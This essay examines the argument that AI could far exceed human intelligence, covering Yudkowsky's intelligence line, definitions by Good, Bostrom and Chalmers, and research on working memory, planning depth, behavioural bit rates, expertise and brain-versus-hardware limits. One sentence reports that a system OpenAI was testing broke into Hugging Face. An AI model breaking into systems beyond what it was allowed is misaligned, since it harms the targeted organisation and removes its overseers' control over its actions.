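# Human cognitive limits and how far AI could exceed human intelligence

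## The argument and its premises

People can hold only a few items in mind at once and look only a few steps ahead, and their brains work slowly compared with electronics. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue from these limits that machines could one day far exceed the most capable people. The argument goes back at least to the 1960s and draws on psychology, biology, computer science and philosophy. Critics dispute nearly every step, including the ideas that all minds can be ranked on a single scale and that more intelligence would keep bringing benefits.

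The argument is most closely tied to a line representing intelligence that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, often drew in his lectures. *My Childhood Role Model* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes two versions. The first runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein, the range of minds people deal with in everyday life. In the second, which he prefers, the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end, with the two humans side by side, and the line continues far to the right. He puts the two humans together because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he suggests that only minor genetic differences, "engine tweaks", separate them. He considers the gap between the village idiot and a chimpanzee to be in a different class.

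Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, saw the drawing at the Singularity Summit in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be far off to the right. Yudkowsky, who recounts the exchange, does not give Hofstadter's reasons. He attributed the disagreement to culture, because he had read about planet-sized computers at twelve and had pictured those at the right-hand end. He also reports Carl Shulman's observation that some academics seem to space the whole series evenly, from mouse through college professor to "transhuman", with Einstein beyond that.

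Yudkowsky admits in the same essay that generalizing from fiction is a fallacy. This matters because anatomy can at best support the crowding on the left of the line. Determining whether anything could ever occupy the long stretch on the right takes different evidence.

### What would count as a wide margin

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the earliest definition still in use in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called such a machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Many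 quotations omit this condition, but the science-fiction writer Vinge includes it.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, among them social skills, general wisdom and creative work in science. This definition excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can, but are not intellects that someone could hold a real-time conversation with. His book *Superintelligence* (2014), quoted in Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This later definition drops the comparison with the best brains. If we restore that comparison, superintelligence means a system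 that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains of interest.

Bostrom's book also divides superintelligence into three forms:

- **Speed superintelligence** does what a human mind does, only faster, so that the outside world would seem very slow to it.
- **Collective superintelligence** combines many smaller intellects whose joint performance outstrips that of any existing cognitive system. It does best on work that splits into parts.
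- **Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks vastly better. Bostrom's analogy is with animals that fall short of human abilities however intensively people train them.

Some writers doubt that speed belongs on this list. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, assumes in *The Singularity* (2010) that speed and intelligence are independent, so running the same mind faster does not make it more intelligent. Wilks (2019) is more sceptical. He argues that pattern recognition requires a large memory that can be searched efficiently, and that enough parallel hardware can always supply raw speed, so he finds it hard to connect speed with any advance in a program's intelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, sets out his partial answer. The three forms differ in "direct reach", the tasks each does well, but have the same "indirect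 reach", because each could eventually produce the others. A fast mind could spend its extra years designing a better one. That works only if enough hours of ordinary thinking add up to extraordinary thinking, which is close to what Wilks doubts.

Chalmers also gives the boldest measure of a wide margin. He uses AI+ for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++, or superintelligence, for one far beyond that. As an illustration, he suggests a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This is weak as a measure because nobody has a unit for the difference in intelligence between a mouse and a human. Chalmers recognises the difficulty. For any intelligence measure on which his argument succeeds, there will almost certainly be a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails, so he restricts the argument to measures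 that fit ordinary judgements of intelligence well enough. One of his suggestions is to fix a multiple of human intelligence, such as a hundred times. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, includes the objection that a supercomputer might be to a person as an elephant is to a mouse, with far more machinery but no comparable gain in what it can do.

### The premises

Nobody has to accept an intelligence explosion to accept that machines could end up far above people. The case for a wide margin can do without it, and takes five premises:

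1. The brain limits human decisions. People choose under bounded rationality, which means as well as limited time, information and computing ability allow.
2. These limits come from human biology and not from what is possible for a thinking system.
3. Humans fill a narrow part of the range of possible minds, that is, of all the systems that could think, evolved or built.
4. Tasks that matter have useful headroom: a distance between the best human performance and the best performance possible.
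5. Machines can cover much of that distance.

If all five premises hold, advanced AI could exceed the best humans by a wide margin. The premises do not establish how soon this would happen.

Yudkowsky bases his case for the first two premises on the brain's history. He says humans evolved to hunt on the savanna and argue over the meat, so Einstein did physics with a brain that had evolved for other work. People need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without pencil and paper. Bostrom made the second premise explicit in a 2009 piece for Edge, where he called human brain power arguably the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of civilization. He added that, unlike the speed of light, it is not a fixed constant.

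Premises 1 and 2 do not establish premise 4 on their own, because a limit can be real, biological and removable even if removing it would gain very little. Yudkowsky offers one calculation relevant to how much room for improvement exists. If having an important insight takes five minutes, a mind that did nothing else for sixteen waking hours a day would have 5,760 insights a month. He grants that humans cannot work this efficiently. The figure also depends on the next insight always being available, with no experiment to wait for, so it is better read as an upper bound on one kind of waste than as an estimate of what a better mind would achieve. Chalmers argues more broadly that human processing is unlikely to be anywhere near physical limits. That is plausible, but it leaves open how much extra processing would improve performance on a given task.

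Chalmers supports premise 5 by arguing that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should in principle be able to produce it much faster. Going beyond the human level requires what he calls an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. Copying a brain neuron by neuron is not obviously extendible, because past a certain point a more faithful copy is no more intelligent than the original. He considers machine learning more promising because engineers can improve the learning algorithm and train systems for longer.

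His own argument goes further than premise 5 because it requires each generation of machines to design a better one. It rests on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. He points out that this could fail. If a 10% gain in one generation led to a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain would never exceed about 21%, and there would be no explosion. This would not by itself refute the five premises, because machines might still surpass the best humans in another way, such as through better training methods that people devise.

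A related claim is that people may be unable to tell how far a machine surpasses them. It often appears alongside these premises but does not depend on them. Yudkowsky makes it in passing when he remarks that a chimpanzee could not tell Einstein from the village idiot. The gap could be wide and still easy to measure, since a chess player can count their losses without understanding the winner's moves. Even a modest gap could be hard to see if only a better mind could check the work. Evidence that people misjudge machines therefore doesn't show that the machines are far ahead.

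### Three meanings of "narrow"

Much of the disagreement over the drawing comes from premise 3, where "narrow" can mean a small difference in brain design, a small difference in performance, or little time and effort needed to get from one level to the next.

Yudkowsky is writing about distance "in the space of brain designs", and in that sense it is hard to deny that two humans are close. But his evidence, a list of brain parts that humans share, is weaker than his conclusion. A chimpanzee also has a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so the same list would place it close to Einstein too. Showing that the chimpanzee is further away requires weighing differences in size and wiring, and there is no agreed way to do that.

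Hofstadter's remark makes most sense as a claim about performance, though this is a guess at what he meant. On that reading, the distances between Einstein, the village idiot and the chimpanzee depend almost entirely on the task. In theoretical physics, Einstein is far ahead of the other two, who are both at zero. In learning a native language, Einstein and the village idiot are close together and the chimpanzee is far behind.

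A third way to compare gaps in intelligence is by the time and effort needed to cross them. Evolution took millions of years to get from the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees to people, whereas ordinary variation produces both gifted and ungifted children in every generation. For AI, this measure is how long machines take to get from the level of a weak human performer to that of the best. The answer need not follow from the other two measures, since even a tiny design change can take decades to find.

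In a remark reprinted on organism.earth, Bostrom says humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" and filled that niche because they got there first. If he is right, evolution had not reached an optimum when it produced humans. But his remark is about where the species stands relative to what biology allows, so it implies nothing about how widely individual humans differ.

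Distinguishing similarity in design from similarity in performance changes what Hofstadter's objection would prove. If Einstein and the village idiot are close in design but far apart in performance, then small changes in a brain can produce large gains in ability, which supports premises 4 and 5. A narrow range of human performance, however, doesn't guarantee that better performance is possible. Most adults can learn to play noughts and crosses without losing, for example, and they perform alike because perfect play is the limit.

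### Which premise each critic denies

Few critics dispute premise 1 as a statement about brains without tools. They argue over whether machines should be compared with such brains. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare machines with people who have tools. They deny premise 4, holding that on some important tasks such people are already near the limit.

Premise 2 has drawn less direct criticism. Bostrom treats past rises in human intelligence as steps toward superintelligence. Wilks objects that there is no general agreement that human intelligence rises at all, since the Flynn effect, the long rise in IQ scores, is widely disputed. He may be right about the scores, but the premise doesn't depend on them, because it concerns only whether a system without a human body would share human limits.

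Hofstadter denies premise 3, at least on the performance reading. People who reject any single scale of intelligence go further and say the premise has no definite meaning.

Two other critics, Anderson (2010) and Lawrence (2016), reject premise 4 because, in Sotala's summary, they think the world is too unpredictable. They argue that past a certain point, the number of possibilities to evaluate grows so fast that each further gain requires exponentially more resources. Errors also accumulate, as in weather forecasting, where small imprecisions in the starting measurements grow until the forecast is useless. Sotala accepts that these limits exist but replies that this doesn't show humans are anywhere near them. His reply is sound, but it leaves open how far humans are from the limits, which probably differs from one task to another.

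The oldest objections are to premise 5. Chalmers cites J. R. Lucas, Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose, who argued on different grounds that no computer program could match human thought. He answers that a machine need not be a conventional computer. If the brain relies on some special physical process, engineers could in principle build devices that use it. John Searle and Ned Block object that a perfect imitation of human behaviour might lack a mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, which seems fair when the question is how far AI could outperform humans. The elephant comparison is harder to dismiss, because even if the machine works, scaling it up might not make it better.

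Nobody had built a superintelligence by September 2026, but AI agents were already working independently and together, and a system OpenAI was testing had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, Max Tegmark of MIT described superintelligence as an old idea that was now close to being realized. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News that current systems were "nowhere near matching or exceeding the general capabilities of humans".

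## What limits human decisions

Herbert Simon argued in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that people cannot make decisions the way economists of the time usually assumed, by knowing every available option, working out what each would lead to and picking the best. In his model, a person considers options one at a time and takes the first satisfactory one. Someone selling a house, for instance, sets an acceptable price and takes the first offer that reaches it, without estimating every offer that might come later. The seller raises that price if good offers come easily and lowers it if none come. Simon soon named this method "satisficing", and he called the broader idea "bounded rationality".

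Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, still starts from the fuller model, which Dominitz and Manski (2025) set out in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. The decision-maker has a set of possible actions and a set of possible states of the world, and a function w(c, s) gives the benefit of action c if the true state is s. The first step is to discard every dominated action, meaning one that some other action equals or beats in every state and beats in at least one. The second is to choose among the remaining actions, for which there is hardly ever a rule that is best in every state. Dominitz and Manski report near-consensus on the first step, provided that finding the dominated actions takes no effort. For a person it nearly always takes some, since it means working out w for each action in each state.

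The number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of choices. A family planning a move might have six things to settle (the city, the job, the neighbourhood, the school, the loan and the date), with three options for each. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 729 complete plans. At ten seconds a plan, considering them all would take about two hours of unbroken attention, and a seventh choice with three options would push that past six hours. The family has to compare whole plans because the choices affect one another. For example, the best job may be in the city with the worst schools. If the choices were independent, the family could settle each one separately and judge only 18 options. In practice people discard options early. Ruling out one option for each choice still leaves 64 plans, and the best plan may be among those discarded. Computers face the same growth, but they can handle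 many more choices before it becomes unmanageable.

### Working memory

Comparing even a few of those plans means keeping them in mind, and psychologists have measured how much people can hold. In the classic test, an experimenter reads out a list of digits, letters or words, and the longest list someone can repeat in order is their memory span. George Miller reviewed these experiments in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) and found spans of around seven items. He was struck by how little the span depended on the amount of information in each item. People managed about nine binary digits, which carry one bit each, and about five one-syllable English words. A word drawn at random from a list of a thousand carries about ten bits, so five such words carry more than five times as much information as the nine digits.

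Miller concluded that memory span has to be measured in chunks. A chunk is a group of elements that a person already knows as a unit, linked strongly to each other and weakly to everything else in mind at the time. Someone who knows the abbreviations BBC, NHS and USA can remember their nine letters as three chunks instead of nine. Miller described a psychologist, Sidney Smith, who trained himself to convert groups of binary digits into single larger numbers and could then repeat about 40 binary digits after one hearing. Smith was holding roughly as many chunks as before, but each chunk contained more digits.

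Nelson Cowan argued in *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001) that seven is too high an estimate of how many items short-term memory can hold, because people taking the classic test silently repeat the list and group the items. He collected experiments that make both difficult. In one kind, a screen shows coloured squares too briefly to name, then shows them again, sometimes with one colour changed, and the viewer says whether anything changed. People do this almost perfectly with up to three or four squares and get steadily worse with more. In another kind, a spoken list stops without warning, so the listener cannot prepare the last few items. Cowan estimated the limit at about four chunks, with most adults between three and five. Psychologists still disagree about whether memory has a fixed number of places or a single resource spread more thinly over more items. On either view,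 someone comparing more than a handful of unfamiliar plans will lose track of some of them.

Chunks can contain other chunks, and mathematicians use this deliberately. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) explains that a definition gives a short name to a long expression, and later definitions can then use the name. It cites work by Aksenov and colleagues on Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that a computer can check. The length of a definition with every name written out in full grows exponentially with the number of layers beneath it, while the length that people read stays roughly constant. So a limit of four chunks does not cap how complicated a thought can be, but it does restrict how many separate things a person can relate to one another at once. The limit matters most when a problem is new and the person has no ready-made chunks for it.

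### Looking ahead

Many decisions also require people to imagine what would happen next. Gary Klein is a psychologist who studies how firefighters, nurses and military officers make decisions at work. In *Sources of Power* (1998), he reports that the sequences people imagined rarely involved more than about three factors driving events, or more than about six steps from one state to the next. For example, one expert predicted how Poland's economy would respond to the market reforms of 1990 using three factors: inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange.

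Klein attributed the limit to working memory, since people had to keep the whole sequence in their heads. His evidence is weaker than the evidence on memory span, because it comes largely from people's descriptions of their own thinking, and the researchers had to decide what counted as one factor or one transition. An expert may also compress several transitions into one without noticing. The limits of three factors and six transitions are therefore best treated as rules of thumb. Even so, they fall far short of what the family needs, because a simulation with six transitions follows only one of the 729 plans from start to finish.

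Psychologists can avoid relying on self-reports by working backwards from people's choices. van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, did this with a game in which two players take turns to place pieces on a board of four by nine squares and the first to get four in a row wins. It has about 12 quadrillion possible unfinished positions, so nobody can search it exhaustively, but it is simple enough to model. Their computer model of a player works like this:

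1. It gives each position a score by counting certain patterns of pieces and weighting them.
2. It looks ahead along the line of play that currently seems best for both sides, scores the new positions, and repeats.
3. It drops branches that score badly.
4. It adds random noise to the scores and randomly overlooks some patterns, to imitate human error and lapses of attention.

The researchers adjusted these settings until the model's choices matched a particular person's as closely as possible. Planning depth is the length of the best line of play in the tree that the fitted model builds. In games between people, the model correctly predicted 41% of moves not used in the fitting, well above chance. It also predicted, less precisely, how long people would think and where on the board they would look. Observers who knew the game could tell the model's play from human play only 55% of the time.

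The best fit was a depth of four to six moves, including the opponent's replies, which is only two or three of the player's own turns. Depth grew with practice. Over five laboratory sessions, the depth of thirty players increased by about a quarter of a move per session, or one move overall. Their Elo rating, a number computed from game results that predicts how often one player beats another, rose by about 90 points. On the usual formula, a player who gains 90 points is expected to score about 63% against their former self. The researchers attributed 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns, while slightly worse scoring of positions lowered their rating by about seven. Among 1,000 users of a mobile game who played at least 100 games each, depth grew by a similar amount.

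The growth in depth is better established than the figure of four to six. Van Opheusden and colleagues point out that the model often keeps searching after its choice has settled, whereas people tend to stop. When they added a rule for stopping early, the estimated depth fell, but it still grew with experience. Players' own accounts and some earlier studies also gave lower numbers. The first few moves in a plan are concrete, but the later ones are much vaguer.

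Another of their experiments shows that looking further ahead doesn't always help. Thirty people played with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 seconds a move. They planned more deeply when they had more time but played no better. The model suggests that people with 20 seconds overlooked more of the patterns on the board, which cancelled the benefit of the extra search. This matters for any argument from human limits to machine superiority, because relaxing one limit may gain very little while another still holds people back.

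### Ten bits a second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour as a whole is limited to about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so ten bits are enough to pick out one possibility from about a thousand. Zheng and Meister calculate this rate from the number of different actions a person could take in a given time, ignoring variations that make no difference to the task.

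Their first calculation is for a typist copying a manuscript. A fast typist manages 120 words a minute, which is two words a second. Counting five characters to a word, that makes ten keystrokes a second. It would be natural to work out the information in each keystroke from the number of keys, but English is so predictable that the next letter is often easy to guess. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that each character of English adds only about one bit of new information. The rate is therefore:

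2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

The result of this calculation depends mostly on Shannon's figure. If each keystroke were a free choice among 30 keys, it would carry nearly five bits and the total would be about 49 bits per second. Zheng and Meister defend the lower figure by noting that typists slow down drastically when copying random characters, which suggests that their normal speed depends on the predictability of English. Meister illustrated the result in an interview with The Transmitter by saying that a typist could produce roughly a thousand different strings of letters in the next second.

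Slow fingers don't seem to explain the limit of roughly 10 bits per second. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. A cube has about 2 to the power of 65 arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. In a record solve of 12.78 seconds, the competitor spent about 5.5 seconds studying the cube, a rate of almost 12 bits per second with little need for fast movement. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards took in about 18 bits per second. Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 is an order-of-magnitude estimate, and their examples range from about 5 to 50 bits per second, including 39 for speech and 30 to 50 for recognising objects.

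"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" estimates that the human senses take in about a billion bits per second. Each colour-detecting cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and an eye has about six million of them, which gives about 1.6 billion. Dividing a billion by the paper's estimate of ten bits per second for human behaviour gives its headline ratio of 100 million to one.

In a published comment that Xie and Alanwar summarise, the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski accept that the limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but deny that it applies to the unconscious control of movement, which they say occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He found the case for a low rate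 in conscious tasks "pretty airtight".

Jiang (2026) shows in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* how much these figures depend on what counts as information. When someone turns one face of a Rubik's cube, only their choice of face counts, because their grip, muscle coordination and small corrections by touch all serve that choice. The ratio of 100 million is therefore a poor measure of how much the brain wastes, since it compares everything the eye could transmit with only the behavioural distinctions that matter to the task. The figure of ten bits is more useful here because it describes deliberate decisions, which are the subject of the argument about AI. Jiang cautions, however, that all the measurements come from people acting through their bodies, so they cannot rule out a faster stream of thought inside.

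A low rate of output is also different from a low capacity to work things out. Naming one plan out of 729 takes about 9.5 bits, which is roughly a second's worth of behaviour. The family takes so long because they have to find the plan they want to name. Zheng and Meister also observe that deliberate thought seems to follow only one line at a time, which matters more here than the rate. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although a player who could examine many lines at once would have a powerful advantage. Meister told Scientific American that the inability to do this is "a deep mystery".

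### How experts manage

Klein found that experienced fire commanders usually made good decisions quickly without comparing options. Sotala describes the model Klein built on such cases, called recognition-primed decision-making. In this model, a commander who recognises a situation as familiar, for example as a typical garage fire, also knows a sensible goal, which cues to watch, what should happen next and the usual response. If the situation is unfamiliar, the commander runs a mental simulation. A firefighter working out how to lift someone to safety might imagine attaching the harness at one point, see that it would put dangerous force on the body, and then imagine using another point.

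This is close to Simon's picture of someone who takes the first satisfactory option, but an experienced person's first option is usually a good one. A relocation adviser who has handled hundreds of family moves can approach the 729 plans the same way, starting with one that suited a similar family and changing whatever doesn't fit.

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master replaced about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master's advantage almost disappeared. A store of familiar patterns could explain this result, because it would let the master see several pieces as one chunk, whereas better general memory would have helped with random positions too.

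Researchers have long argued over whether chess players get better mainly by recognising patterns or by searching further ahead. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, treat the four-in-a-row study as an important contribution to that debate because it found that stronger players search deeper. But the two explanations are compatible. When van Opheusden and colleagues asked players to reconstruct positions, stronger players were better specifically at reconstructing the patterns that the researchers' model uses to score the board. Someone who sees those patterns faster can judge more positions in the same time and so search further ahead.

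People can learn useful patterns only if the patterns exist and someone or something corrects their mistakes. Sotala reproduces a 1992 list by the psychologist James Shanteau of occupations in which, by general agreement, experts perform well or badly. Weather forecasters, chess masters, test pilots and accountants perform well. Clinical psychologists, court judges, parole officers, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts perform badly. Weather forecasters face the same kind of question every day and soon find out whether they were right, while an intelligence analyst may face a new kind of question each time and never find out.

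Daniel Kahneman, known for his research on errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who admired expert intuition, wrote a joint paper in 2009 to find out where they disagreed. They agreed that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The situation must contain stable relationships between the cues a person can see and what happens next, and the person must have practised for a long time with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting largely meets the first condition, but predicting the price of a single share, or political events many years ahead, does not. Poker has stable relationships but also a lot of luck, so a skilled player can make the best move and still lose.

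In several of the occupations on Shanteau's bad list, people can never get part of the feedback on their decisions. A parole board that keeps someone in prison doesn't find out how that person would have behaved outside, and an employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job. Dominitz and Manski discuss the same problem in medicine and public policy, where nobody can observe how a patient who received one treatment would have responded to another. Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't solve it. That takes a different kind of data or assumptions about the missing outcomes. Dominitz and Manski see no sign that current machine learning systems will handle this better than people do. They may be wrong about the machines, but they draw an important distinction between bad decisions that come from a limited brain and those that come from missing information. A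 more capable mind with the same information would improve only the first kind.

Shanteau's list doesn't show which kind of failure occurs in each occupation. For example, it includes intelligence analysts among the poor performers. But the best amateurs in a large forecasting contest later did better than analysts who had classified information, so at least some of what looked unpredictable in 1992 was predictable.

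### Mistakes that make sense

Psychologists have documented many biases, which are errors that people make consistently in one direction. In anchoring, for example, people who start from a particular number, even an arbitrary one, tend to give final estimates too close to it. Such errors don't necessarily show that people are irrational.

Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths reject that conclusion in *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020). They argue that the right standard for a person is the best use of the brain that the person has. Of all the ways of thinking a brain could carry out, the resource-rational one has the highest value of:

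expected benefit of the resulting decision − expected cost of the thinking

To study how people make decisions, a researcher first specifies the problem a person is trying to solve, then the mental operations available and the resources each one uses, including time and mental effort. The researcher works out which strategy would best balance good results against the resources used, compares it with what people do, and revises the assumptions if the two don't match.

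An example with invented numbers shows how this could explain anchoring. Suppose that someone's first guess is wrong by 32 units and that each round of further thought halves the error. They lose 1 point for every unit of error that remains and 3 points for every round of thought. The first round reduces the error by 16 units, the second by 8, the third by 4 and the fourth by 2, so they should stop after the third, with an error of 4. Their answers would be consistently biased towards their first guesses, but they would lose more points overall if they thought for longer.

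If anchoring comes from a sensible decision to stop thinking, as the theory holds, it should increase when the penalty for taking time is high and decrease when the penalty for mistakes is high. Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues found both effects in experiments published in 2018. Van Opheusden and colleagues note that when people plan, they come close to the best possible rule for deciding when to stop looking ahead, which also fits the theory.

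I find the approach persuasive for biases like these, where researchers can vary the cost of thinking and see what changes.

The argument is weaker where researchers can only guess at the cost, because almost any behaviour looks optimal if they can choose the costs afterwards.

Even if Lieder and Griffiths are right about every bias, human cognitive limits remain. Their formula takes the brain's capacities as given and measures how well people use them. The same formula would give a different answer for a system with a smaller penalty for computation. In the anchoring example, a system with a penalty of 0.6 for each round of thought should continue for five rounds and finish with an error of 1. The person and the system would both have stopped at the right point, but the system would be more accurate. Similarly, a family that compares five of the 729 plans may be using its evening perfectly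 well, while a computer with the same information about the family's preferences could compare them all.

How much that advantage helps depends on the task. In the anchoring example, the person's three rounds of thought remove 28 units of error, and the system's two extra rounds remove only three more. In the family's case, the gain from having a computer search all 729 plans depends on whether the best one is slightly better or much better than the best of their five.

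## Which human limits come from biology

Human thinking takes time and effort because it runs on living tissue. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith lists the resulting constraints on the brain's cell count, energy, signal speed and frequency, memory, component reliability, and input and output. He thinks it very likely that systems free of some or all of these constraints could learn and reason much better than people.

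The table compares the brain with computers. Most of its hardware examples come from Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022. A synapse is a junction where one neuron passes signals to another.

| Constraint | Brain | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parts | About 86 billion neurons and 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses, all inside the skull | 80 billion transistors on one H100, and tens of thousands of chips in a large data centre |
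| Energy | About 20 watts | Up to 700 watts for one H100 |
| Signal speed | Up to about 120 metres a second | 300 million metres a second for light |
| Signal frequency | About 200 a second at peak, and probably under one on average | About 2 billion clock cycles a second |
| Memory | Tens to hundreds of terabytes, at a few bits per synapse | 80 gigabytes of fast memory on one H100, with room to add more chips and disks |
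| Reliability | The chance that a signal gets across a synapse ranges from under 10% to over 90% | Errors are rare, and computers correct many of them automatically |
| Output | About 39 bits a second in speech | 400 billion bits a second over one fast network link |

Comparing neuron and transistor counts understates the brain's power, because a neuron combines signals from thousands of synapses while a transistor only switches on and off. Even by a low estimate, storing what the brain's synapses hold would take the memory of more than 700 H100 GPUs.

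Bostrom's *Superintelligence* highlights the two rows where the gap looks widest. Two billion clock cycles a second is 10 million times 200 firings a second, and the speed of light is 2.5 million times 120 metres a second. Carlsmith puts the second ratio at about a million because he rounds the speed of nerve signals up to hundreds of metres a second.

Neither figure is a ratio of thinking speeds, because a circuit does only a small operation in one clock cycle, such as adding two numbers, and the brain's neurons all work at the same time. The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out in 1982 that people recognise a picture in about half a second, which leaves time for only about a hundred neural steps in a row. Conventional programs needed millions of steps for the same task, so the brain must do most of the work in parallel.

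Language models allow a more direct comparison. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in early 2025 that its models wrote 20 to 22 tokens a second for each user, where a token is a word or part of one. That is about 16 words a second, or six times the speed of ordinary speech. The chips ran at well over a billion cycles a second, but each token took about 74 billion calculations. Writing speed is only a rough guide to thinking speed, but a factor of six is far smaller than a factor of 10 million.

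The ratio of 2.5 million compares signal speeds, but signals in computers usually have farther to travel than signals in the brain. At 120 metres a second, a signal crosses a 15-centimetre brain in 1.25 thousandths of a second. Light crosses a 300-metre data centre in one millionth of a second, so its advantage in crossing time is a factor of about 1,250.

Adding hardware also doesn't always remove the corresponding human limit. Sotala points out that human working memory isn't like a computer's, so engineers running a brain simulation couldn't make it hold more than about four chunks just by installing more memory chips. Some psychologists think that people with better working memory are better at separating relevant from irrelevant information, which may depend on how the brain's networks are organised. If so, the limit would still be biological, but removing it would take a different design.

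### How much computing the brain does

Carlsmith had tried to put a single number on the brain's computing power in an earlier report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He measured it in FLOP/s, the number of basic arithmetic operations a computer performs each second. His main estimate has three steps:

1. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (10¹⁵ is a 1 followed by 15 zeros).
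2. Each synapse receives a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second.
3. Reproducing what matters about each signal, including its part in learning, takes about 1 to 100 operations, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

He departs most from earlier writers in the second step, where some of them assumed about 100 signals a second. He bases this step mainly on the brain's energy use. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that if neurons in the cortex averaged even 1.8 firings a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

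Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) would more likely than not be enough to match the brain at any task, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. One Nvidia H100 chip can reach about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the precision commonly used for AI.

The range is so wide because neuroscientists don't know which details of the brain matter. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Estimates scaled up from the retina disagree even more. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated in 1988 that the retina performs about a billion calculations a second, and scaled that up by size to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Newer models that predict the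 retina's signals need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina alone, which would put the whole brain at 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith gives these figures less weight because the retina is unusually specialised.

He compares his project to counting the bricks in an old bridge to find out whether you have enough to build another. That many bricks would be enough, but a better engineer might need far fewer. For the same reason, we can't infer from the estimate how capable a system with a hundred times the brain's computing power would be.

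Physics allows far more computation than this. Landauer's principle, which the physicist Jared Kaplan discussed with Carlsmith in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020), sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. The minimum is:

Boltzmann's constant × temperature × ln 2

At body temperature this minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased, so 20 watts is enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Anders Sandberg, who studies the future of technology, published a bound about twice as high because he used a smaller energy per bit. Even if every arithmetic operation erased a thousand bits, 20 watts would allow about 7,000 times as many operations a second as Carlsmith's central figure. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that nerve cells use between 100,000 and 100 million times the minimum energy for the information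 they handle. A machine can also draw far more than 20 watts. The physical limits on computation therefore allow far more computation than the brain performs, as Chalmers expected.

### Time, computation and communication

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, explains human intelligence as a response to three limits, which apply to other animals too.

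The first limit is time, because a person has less than a million hours in which to learn everything. Someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would have died before seeing that many. People therefore need strong inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to favour some conclusions before seeing much evidence.

The second limit is computation. Each person has one brain of fixed capacity, so people break problems into parts. A computer can solve any Rubik's cube in 20 moves or fewer by looking up the shortest route in an enormous table. The fastest human solvers work through intermediate goals and take around 50 moves, but a short booklet can explain their method. Some Go moves by AI systems have seemed alien to experts, and Griffiths suggests this is because the moves serve no recognisable subgoal. The systems chose them for a small expected advantage many moves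 later.

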